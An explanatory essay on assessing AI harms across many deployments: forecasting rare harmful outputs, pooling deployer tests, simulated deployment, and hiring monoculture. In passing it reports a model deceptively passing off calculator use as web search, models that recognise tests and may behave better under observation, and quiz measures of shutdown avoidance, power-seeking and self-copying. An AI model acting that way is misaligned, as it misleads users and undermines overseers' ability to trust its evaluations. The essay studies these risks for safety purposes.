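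An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University finds many criticisms of model-centred regulation compelling. It also argues that even if each company reduces the hazards in its own component, this may do little to reduce harm overall. It compares this to rebuilding flood defences after Hurricane Katrina, although weak public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay proposes that deployers assess their particular uses, but not risks to society as a whole. This division of work is realistic, but it leaves the wider assessment to somebody else.

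Evidence about the model alone could cover every use if it showed that the model cannot perform a dangerous task under any realistic conditions, because no deployment could then cause harm by using it for that task. This would limit one part of the total risk without requiring a list of deployers. But a test in one setting does not establish such an inability, since additional tools or training may supply what the model lacked. McDermid and colleagues question how strong this argument can be when nobody fully understands the model. A provider that cannot make this argument has to estimate the harm across all uses, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026.

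Defences at the receiving end, such as email filters, can also protect users from phishing written with any model, including a copy that nobody is monitoring. But the number of phishing emails that get through depends on how many are sent. If criminals send a million and a filter stops 99%, 10,000 get through. If AI lets them send ten million, the filter has to stop 99.9% to keep that number the same. If many companies rely on the same filter, one weakness in it could also expose them all.

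Narayanan and Kapoor's later work gives this kind of protection more prominence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species or a superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study how society can adapt to advanced AI. They favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment, or making models behave as intended, is only one. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and want it to become central.

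The reasoning has also changed since 2024, when the main reason to look beyond the model was that it lacked context, a problem that would remain even if every developer trained its models perfectly. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expected highly capable models to remain widely available, and cited this as their reason for studying protections beyond alignment and access restrictions. A refusal by one model achieves less if an attacker can switch to another. This applies to weapons as well as phishing, so it weakens the case for model-level refusals even where the request clearly reveals the danger. The size of this effect depends on whether the alternatives are as capable and how much delay or difficulty a refusal adds.

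Their announcement sets out a research agenda and does not estimate how much harm resilience could prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor had already acknowledged in 2024 that defences outside the model can place large burdens on everyone else. For example, now that anyone can generate a realistic video, people need other ways to tell whether a recording is genuine. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers should bear some of these burdens, because developers profit from the beneficial uses, but saw no legal way to make them do so.

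## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A model can also cause harm through behaviour so rare that no deployer has seen it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million replies would happen about 2,500 times a day. The retailer's 3,000 tests would have a 0.3% chance of catching it.

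Researchers have found ways to learn more from each test, so even a set of tests with no failures can support a forecast as well as an upper limit. Deployers could also learn more by combining their results.

### Elicitation probability

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. Most tests take one answer per request and record a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measured the elicitation probability of each request, which is the chance that the model produces a given unwanted behaviour when it answers once:

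p(x) = P(the answer to request x shows the behaviour)

If the model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 times, the request has an elicitation probability of 0.001. A test that samples only one answer would almost always record a pass, as it would if the probability were one in a billion.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harmful behavior testers can miss by checking only one answer per request. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five openly available models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

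### Three measures of risk at scale

Jones and colleagues define three measures for a deployment that receives n requests, x₁ to xₙ:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the requests: max p(xᵢ).
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ: P(p(x) > τ).
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each request once: 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂)) … (1 − p(xₙ)).

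The measures can give very different results. Suppose a million requests each have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The worst-query risk is one in a million, and no request exceeds a threshold of 1%, yet the aggregate risk is 63%. A single request with an elicitation probability of 63% among a million harmless ones would give the same aggregate risk. A developer could block that one request, but in the first case there is no particular request to block.

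Aggregate risk corresponds to total risk when total risk means the probability of at least one failure. The sum of the elicitation probabilities is the expected number of failures.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest requests

A larger deployment receives more requests, so its riskiest request is likely to be worse. Jones and colleagues write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only 1 request in n reaches:

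P(p(x) ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n

Q(n) is the forecast worst-query risk among n requests. A developer with 1,000 test requests can estimate Q(100) directly from the data but has to extrapolate to get Q(100,000).

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. One type is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is close to a straight line when you plot the logarithm of the share of values above a given level against that level.

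Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, then for high scores:

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here a is negative. For the score that only 1 request in n exceeds, the left side is ln(1/n), or −ln n. Solving for that score and converting it back to a probability gives:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

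Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

To find a and b, they use ordinary least squares to fit a straight line to the ten highest scores among the test requests. They then extend the line to the number of requests expected in deployment.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 test requests, the tenth-riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the riskiest has one in 10,000, with the others between them on the line. In powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ at n = 100 and 10⁻⁴ at n = 1,000. On a Gumbel tail, every tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds:

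| Number of requests | Forecast for the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 10,000,000 | 16% |

A deployer that handles 10,000 requests a day would forecast that its riskiest request produces the behaviour about 0.2% of the time. If 1,000 deployers each handle that many requests of the same kind, the riskiest of their 10 million daily requests would produce it about 16% of the time. A deployer cannot calculate the second figure without knowing how much everyone else uses the model.

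The theory does not guarantee a Gumbel tail, since the scores could follow one of the other two types. Jones and colleagues support their choice by analogy with training, where a model's average error on text falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Drawing more requests and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. Their forecasts also often worked when they tried them, which is better support than the analogy.

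### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 hazardous chemical and biological topics and had a model write 100,000 requests about each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. These models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the results are evidence about the forecasting method but not much evidence about the risk from current models.

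From 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others and compared it with the measured value. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so it extrapolated from ordinary requests as well as risky ones. They report errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| Measure | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, baseline |
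|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, which is close enough to be useful. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The probabilities were so small that the absolute error still averaged under two percentage points.

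Adding test requests improved the Gumbel method's forecasts much more than the baseline's. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work, reports that 86% of forecasts extrapolating from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The Gumbel method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that penalizing underestimates more heavily can change which method is best. In their experiments on very small models, their own method mostly did better than an older one when both kinds of error counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the older method could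 do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might therefore choose a different method from someone worried about false alarms.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues usually measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which took little compute. This shortcut is significant because a model can express the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they drew at least 100 answers to each request and searched each answer for a keyword that signaled the harmful information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

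Another experiment more closely resembles many deployers sharing a model. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different personalities and jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. For each prompt, they measured how likely the model was to choose a bad option in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecast was for the worst system prompt, much like asking which deployer's instructions would bring out the worst behaviour.

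The forecasts of that probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 points compared with 18, when the bad option was never the likelier choice in the tests, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choice in a quiz may also differ from what an agent does with real tools.

### Estimating rarer failures in 2026

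Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that measuring the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within about 10% would take about 100 billion runs. Several groups have since found methods that need less compute.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, draw answers from the altered model, and correct for the change:

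estimate of p(x) = average of [P(answer from original) / P(answer from altered)] × h

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This correction makes the estimate right on average, but a poorly chosen altered model can leave it very noisy. The method covers any answer that a judge labels harmful, so it doesn't rely on one fixed sentence.

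Yang and colleagues also use importance sampling but retrain the model's weights to make the rare event more common. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues repeatedly cut an answer short and regenerate the rest. They favour changes that make the answer more unusual, then correct for that preference. Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of itself, measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model.

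| Work | Gain over ordinary sampling | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for probabilities around 1 in 10,000 | Harmful requests to small chat models |
| Dorman and colleagues | Estimates for outputs orders of magnitude rarer, at equal cost | Hard-to-read or improbable text from a children's story model |
| Yang and colleagues | Over 800 times more efficient, for probabilities from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion | The appearance of particular words in text from small models |
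| Pernice and Aranguri | Up to 30 times fewer runs | Harmful requests to a small chat model, Qwen 3 4B |

The gains are not directly comparable because the groups measured different events. Yang and colleagues chose simple word events so that they could check their answers independently, which is much harder for an event such as an agent deleting important data. Liu and colleagues draw every word from the original model, but periodically copy the partly written answers that look most likely to end in failure and drop some of the others. They proved that their estimate is right on average however they sort the partial answers, so misjudging which ones are likely to end in failure only makes the method less efficient.

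All this work estimates risk for specific requests, but a deployer's customers will word their requests differently. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. Rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, in one case raising it from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They could still use 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst-query risk among the rest, so a broad sample of wordings is a better basis for forecasts than a single wording.

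A deployer that reaches the model through an interface cannot use Angell and colleagues' method, which requires the model's weights. The basic form of Dorman and colleagues' method requires only the model's answers, but they have demonstrated it only on a tiny model.

### Adding limits and pooling tests

Deployers can get stronger evidence without a new method. Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same model, and each runs 3,000 tests without a failure and then handles 10,000 tasks a day. By the rule of three, each can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, which allows up to 10 failures a day. The 1,000 separate limits add up to 10,000 failures a day.

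If someone pools all 3 million clean tests and applies the rule once, the limit on the failure rate becomes 3 in 3 million, or 1 in a million. Across the deployers' 10 million daily tasks, that allows about 10 failures a day.

The two answers differ by a factor of 1,000 because adding the deployers' upper limits assumes that every deployer has the highest failure rate that is plausible given its own few tests. If that were true, each deployer would have had only a 5% chance of a clean result, and the chance of 1,000 clean results would be 0.05¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³⁰¹. The combined results therefore almost rule out the scenario behind the 10,000, even though each result is weak evidence on its own.

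The table shows what the deployers would typically find at different true failure rates, if the rate were the same for all of them:

| True failure rate | Failures a day, all deployers | Deployers with clean tests | Failures in the pooled tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 741 of 1,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 970 of 1,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 997 of 1,000 | 3 |

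At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, almost every deployer would see no failures and could not tell the model from a perfect one. Anyone with the pooled results would see about 30 failures and could estimate the rate fairly well.

The collector would need the failures as well as the clean results. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the 259 deployers that found failures do not report their results. The other 741 would contribute 2.2 million clean tests, and the pooled limit would be about 1/74 of the true rate.

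No deployer could easily produce this evidence alone, since 3 million tests would take 1,000 times its original effort. Real use provides more evidence. The deployers together complete 10 million tasks on their first day, so a day without failures would by itself reduce the limit to about 3 failures a day. A single deployer would need 300 days to complete 3 million tasks. But deployers can report only the failures they notice, and many would be harder to spot in daily work than in a test with a known right answer.

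### When pooling goes wrong

Pooling does not require every deployer to have the same failure rate. Let deployer i run mᵢ tests and nᵢ tasks a day, and let pᵢ be its failure rate. If the tests are independent and the rates are small, the chance that all the tests are clean is about:

exp(−(m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + … ))

This probability is at least 5% only if the sum in the brackets, which is the expected number of failures across all the tests, is no more than about 3. In the example, every deployer handles 10,000 tasks a day after 3,000 tests, so the expected number of daily failures is 10/3 times the sum, or at most about 10, however the failure rates vary.

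The limit applies only to the total, though. One deployer could have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and produce all 10 failures. No deployer can take the pooled limit of 1 in a million as its own without good reason to think the deployers' uses are alike.

Test results shouldn't be weighted equally when some deployers use the model much more than others. Suppose one deployer grows to 10 million tasks a day but has contributed only 3,000 tests. Those tests can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so this deployer alone could produce 10,000 failures a day. Dividing 3 by the total number of tests would miss this, because it would count the deployer as a thousandth of all use when it accounts for half. The collector would have to weight the results by use and ask the large deployer for many more tests.

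The tests also have to be independent. If all 1,000 deployers ran the same 3,000 questions, and each question had the same result for every deployer, the pooled results would provide only as much evidence as 3,000 tests. The limit would return to 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 failures a day. Deployers with very different uses might add more independent evidence, but only if they wrote tests for those uses.

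Tests may no longer resemble real tasks after a deployer changes how it uses the model, such as by connecting a new tool or serving another country. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment requests from the same distribution and did not study what happens when the two differ. Pernice and Aranguri point out that the regular pattern in those forecasts may reflect the mix of requests in the dataset more than the randomness of the model's answers. If so, a deployer with a different mix would need to fit its own line.

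When the model is updated, tests of the old version no longer count, whether they are pooled or come from a single deployer. If half the pooled tests used an older version, the remaining 1.5 million would support a limit of about 20 failures a day.

### A provider's pool of real conversations

OpenAI has tried something close to pooling with its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's reply with one from a new model. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new replies and compared those rates with the rates after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

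Simulating conversations largely solves the problem of unrealistic tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test or from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it, so clean results could be misleading no matter how many are pooled.

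OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 involved a kind of deception in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers may be able to fix, and found that changes in what users asked mattered less.

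For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful for misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, where it beat that assumption in 8 of 11 categories. Williams and colleagues also found that many rates varied more during one release than between one release and the next, although OpenAI changed its system prompts and made other adjustments in the meantime. A label such as "GPT-5.2" may therefore be too coarse for a pool that is supposed to contain one model version.

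Even this pool is too small for the rarest failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Across the 1,000 deployers, a failure just below that rate could happen almost 50 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

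Outsiders can do a weaker version of this with public data. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But WildChat consists of people chatting with a general assistant, which has little in common with a refund agent's work.

OpenAI's main dataset has a similar gap. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the Codex coding agent and all traffic through the developer interface, which other companies' products use to access the model. They separately simulated 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, but gave no failure rates for the products that deployers build.

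## Employers who screen applicants with the same model

Pooled tests can measure how often a model fails, but not whether it keeps failing the same people. This matters in hiring because one person often applies to many employers. Suppose ten employers each use an AI model to screen applications, and each wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. An employer could reasonably accept that rate, since human recruiters make mistakes too.

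A good applicant who applies to all ten employers will get one wrongful rejection on average. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the employers use the same model in the same way, their errors are identical and the chance is one in ten. The table also includes a case in which the model misjudges 1 good applicant in 100 for every employer, and each employer's other errors are independent.

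| For a good applicant to all ten employers | Independent errors | One tenth shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful rejections | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 65% | 62% | 10% |
| Chance of ten | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

When all ten employers make identical errors, most good applicants are never wrongly rejected, but a few are wrongly rejected by all ten. This probably raises the expected harm, because someone rejected by all ten may stay unemployed, lose savings and look less attractive to the next employer. Each employer's own records would show only a 10% error rate, whether or not the other employers made the same errors.

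Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field holds the same crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the harm to individuals or groups who get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it with a ratio:

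H = (share of people whom every decision-maker fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here fᵢ is the failure rate of decision-maker i, so the denominator is the share that independent errors would produce. For the ten employers, H is 1 if their errors are independent, 100 million if a tenth of the errors are shared, and a billion if the errors are identical.

### Does sharing parts of a model concentrate its failures?

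Employers rarely use exactly the same system, so *Picking on the Same Person* tests the component-sharing hypothesis, a broader claim that systems built from shared parts tend to fail the same people.

The researchers first tested the effect of shared training data, using credit records and US census responses. They trained several models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. The models were trained either on one shared sample of people or on separate samples of the same size. Sharing a sample generally made the models fail the same people more often, although average error rates were nearly identical in both cases.

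The results for shared general-purpose models were mixed. The researchers built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to the hypothesis, systems trained from scratch concentrated their failures more than systems built on CLIP, a shared image model. Among the CLIP systems, failures were more concentrated when the researchers left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top than when they fine-tuned the whole model. They found the same difference between the two methods in text tasks with a shared language model. An employer that sends résumés to a model through an interface also leaves the weights unchanged, so it is closer to the more concentrated case. However, the models in these experiments were far smaller than today's.

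Failures were also more concentrated on individuals than on racial groups. An audit that compares only groups could therefore pass a set of systems that repeatedly fail the same people.

### One vendor and 156 employers

Four of the five researchers later tested the idea on real hiring decisions. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. pymetrics trained its models on the game results of employees already in the role, then used them to decide whether to recommend each applicant. Employers typically rejected those it did not recommend.

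Forty-two models served more than one employer, so an applicant could fail at two employers on exactly the same score. Few people applied to two employers that shared a model, though. More often, an applicant's scores were linked because pymetrics stored their game results and reused them for 330 days.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, pymetrics declined to recommend 41.8% of applications. If every position had rejected that share independently, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. These estimates are rough because rejection rates varied widely between positions. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a better baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed share of people with no recommendation was above it at every number of applications.

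Some of the excess may come from weak applicants, who get rejected widely even when employers judge them separately and well. The researchers had no independent measure of quality to test this. They also re-analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, and found that rejections by every company were about as common as independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so that experiment had no weak applicants for everyone to reject. The shared vendor could explain the contrast, but so could greater differences among real applicants than among fictional ones.

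The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models, whether or not they had applied for those jobs. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, so by the vendor's measure nobody was unemployable. But to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, applicants would have needed to apply for 25 jobs like those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

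The study covers one vendor with an unusual method, and the vendor's models were not language models, so employers who give résumés to a general-purpose model might see more or less concentration.

### Using several models

The obvious remedy is for employers to use different models, but how much this helps depends on whether those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, with existing answers to multiple-choice questions and with résumé ratings they collected themselves.

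| Data | Models | When two models were both wrong | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard, 14,042 questions | 71 | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard, 12,032 questions | 349 | Same wrong answer 42% of the time | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, employers who all upgrade to the best available models will make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that part of the agreement may come from the questions, since many capable models will choose a wrong answer that is nearly right.

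For the hiring test, 20 models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated a quarter of the pairs by hand and measured how much each model's ratings differed from theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. That probably overstates the error the models share, because any quirk in a human rating affects both models' differences.

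They then simulated markets in which every employer had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers use one model, they all interview the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview. If the employers choose at random and independently, only 0.3% get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20%. Using different models removed most of the exclusion but left far more than independent decisions would. Some exclusion is appropriate, since a few résumés may have suited the job badly, and choosing at random would be a poor way to hire.

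Evidence from forecasting is less encouraging. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent forecasters that n correlated ones are worth when someone averages their forecasts:

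n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With an error correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.6. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model, which makes ten of them equivalent to only 1.4. The 0.77 and 0.68 figures come from different questions and different measures of error, so they do not show that separate models are more alike than copies of the same model.

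Employers who want variety would do better to measure how often two models share mistakes than to rely on brand names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examines 703 pairs of models and finds that differences in how models produce their outputs help predict which pairs share wrong answers, even after accounting for the models' accuracy.

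An employer that averages five models may make fewer mistakes. But if all ten employers use the same average, they still make identical mistakes, so an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects is also rejected by the other nine.

Another remedy, favoured by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of both Bommasani papers, is to add some randomness to each firm's screening. Suppose each of the ten employers sends a recruiter a random 5% of the applications its model rejects. An applicant whom the shared model rejects everywhere then has a 40% chance that at least one recruiter reads their application. If each employer sends 20%, the chance rises to 89%. For a typical pymetrics position, with about 2,400 applications, the 5% rule would add roughly 50 reviews. The employers would not need to coordinate or reveal which model they use.

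### Jobs still get filled

Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the case against monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the number of people without work depends on the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten go without, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Once the first employer hires the applicant it ranks first, the applicant it ranks second can be the next employer's first choice.

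The ten-employer example fixes each employer's rejection rate and ignores what happens to the vacancies. If the ten employers fill every job anyway, then when they all wrongly reject a good applicant, someone else gets the job that applicant would have had. The error changes who is unemployed without changing the total number.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 employers, each with one vacancy. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the employers used one model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. A shared model reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when employers shared a model, and multiplied it by about seven when employers chose at random.

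The argument is less convincing for people whom an algorithm keeps misjudging. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would change its rankings as people gain experience or qualifications, and that separate algorithms can also leave the same person jobless year after year. But some traits that mislead an algorithm do not change. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, a job seeker described by the writer Cathy O'Neil. Behm was repeatedly rejected and eventually learned that all the firms used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition.

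Sharing a model can also hurt employers. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 model, two firms hire in turn, each using either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Each firm may do better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet together they can hire worse people than if both had used recruiters. When the algorithm overrates a weak candidate or overlooks a strong one, the second firm to use it repeats the mistake, whereas a separate recruiter would bring new information.

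The loss seems modest. It was about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples with two firms and about 0.2% in an example with three. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. But an average over everyone hired leaves out the applicants whom every firm rejected.

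Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously. If a shared system gives someone a low score early on, no employer hires them, and nobody learns that they would have done well. Employers with separate systems would hire different people and learn more about who does well.

### Auditing a shared system once

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared system may also make discrimination easier to find and remove, because outcomes depend directly on one algorithm. With ten separate systems, auditors have to examine all ten, and an applicant's outcome also depends on which employer hires first. If the ten employers share one system, a single correction can protect applicants to all of them. A faulty update would also reach all ten, and this kind of common shock matters even more in banking.

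The pymetrics study supports this reply, since researchers could study 156 employers only through one company's records. It also shows how a single audit can go wrong. US regulators check whether any group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Across all the data, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% of the positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have gone forward.

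The vendor-wide average was misleading because each pymetrics client influenced its own model by choosing which employees to use as examples. Employers that share a general-purpose model likewise write their own instructions and criteria, so a correction to the weights might help at one employer and do nothing at another. An auditor would need to test the model in many of its deployments, then follow applicants across them to find those whom every employer rejects.

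Few auditors could get the records needed for this kind of analysis. The vendor pymetrics supplied its data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get such records, and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

### Mobley v. Workday

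A US lawsuit is testing whether a vendor can be legally responsible for screening applicants at many employers. Derek Mobley alleges that software from Workday, which sells personnel systems, blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). Mobley and other applicants allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

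Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three features of Workday's software. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. None of them is a general-purpose model. Workday says that two different companies built them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. The case is therefore about a shared vendor, and the applicants may not have faced the same algorithm.

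Employment law usually applies to the employer. Partly to avoid a loophole in liability, the court let Mobley argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination laws, supported that theory. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. The order, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, makes private suits such as Mobley's more important.

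In May 2025 the judge let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday. The company had stressed the differences among applicants, but the judge treated its sorting and ranking as a unified policy and found the applicants "alike in the central way that matters", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). This preliminary ruling allowed the plaintiffs to notify others who could join. The judge ruled on further motions to dismiss in 2026, but the law firm Duane Morris notes that the June decision was not a final ruling on the merits.

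More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, which it says could include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's role only one job at a time. If the judge agrees, a combined effect would be much harder for the plaintiffs to prove, since each case would contain only a small piece of the evidence. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications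 end in rejection or silence anyway. A proper comparison would need rejection rates for similar applicants.

Even if the plaintiffs won completely, their victory would address only part of the harm in the ten-employer example. Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, so someone whom a model rejects everywhere because of an odd career path or an unusual résumé layout would probably have no claim. A company that provides a general-purpose model would also be less directly involved in hiring decisions than Workday, which sells its software for that purpose. However, some US states are starting to give developers and deployers their own duties on discrimination.

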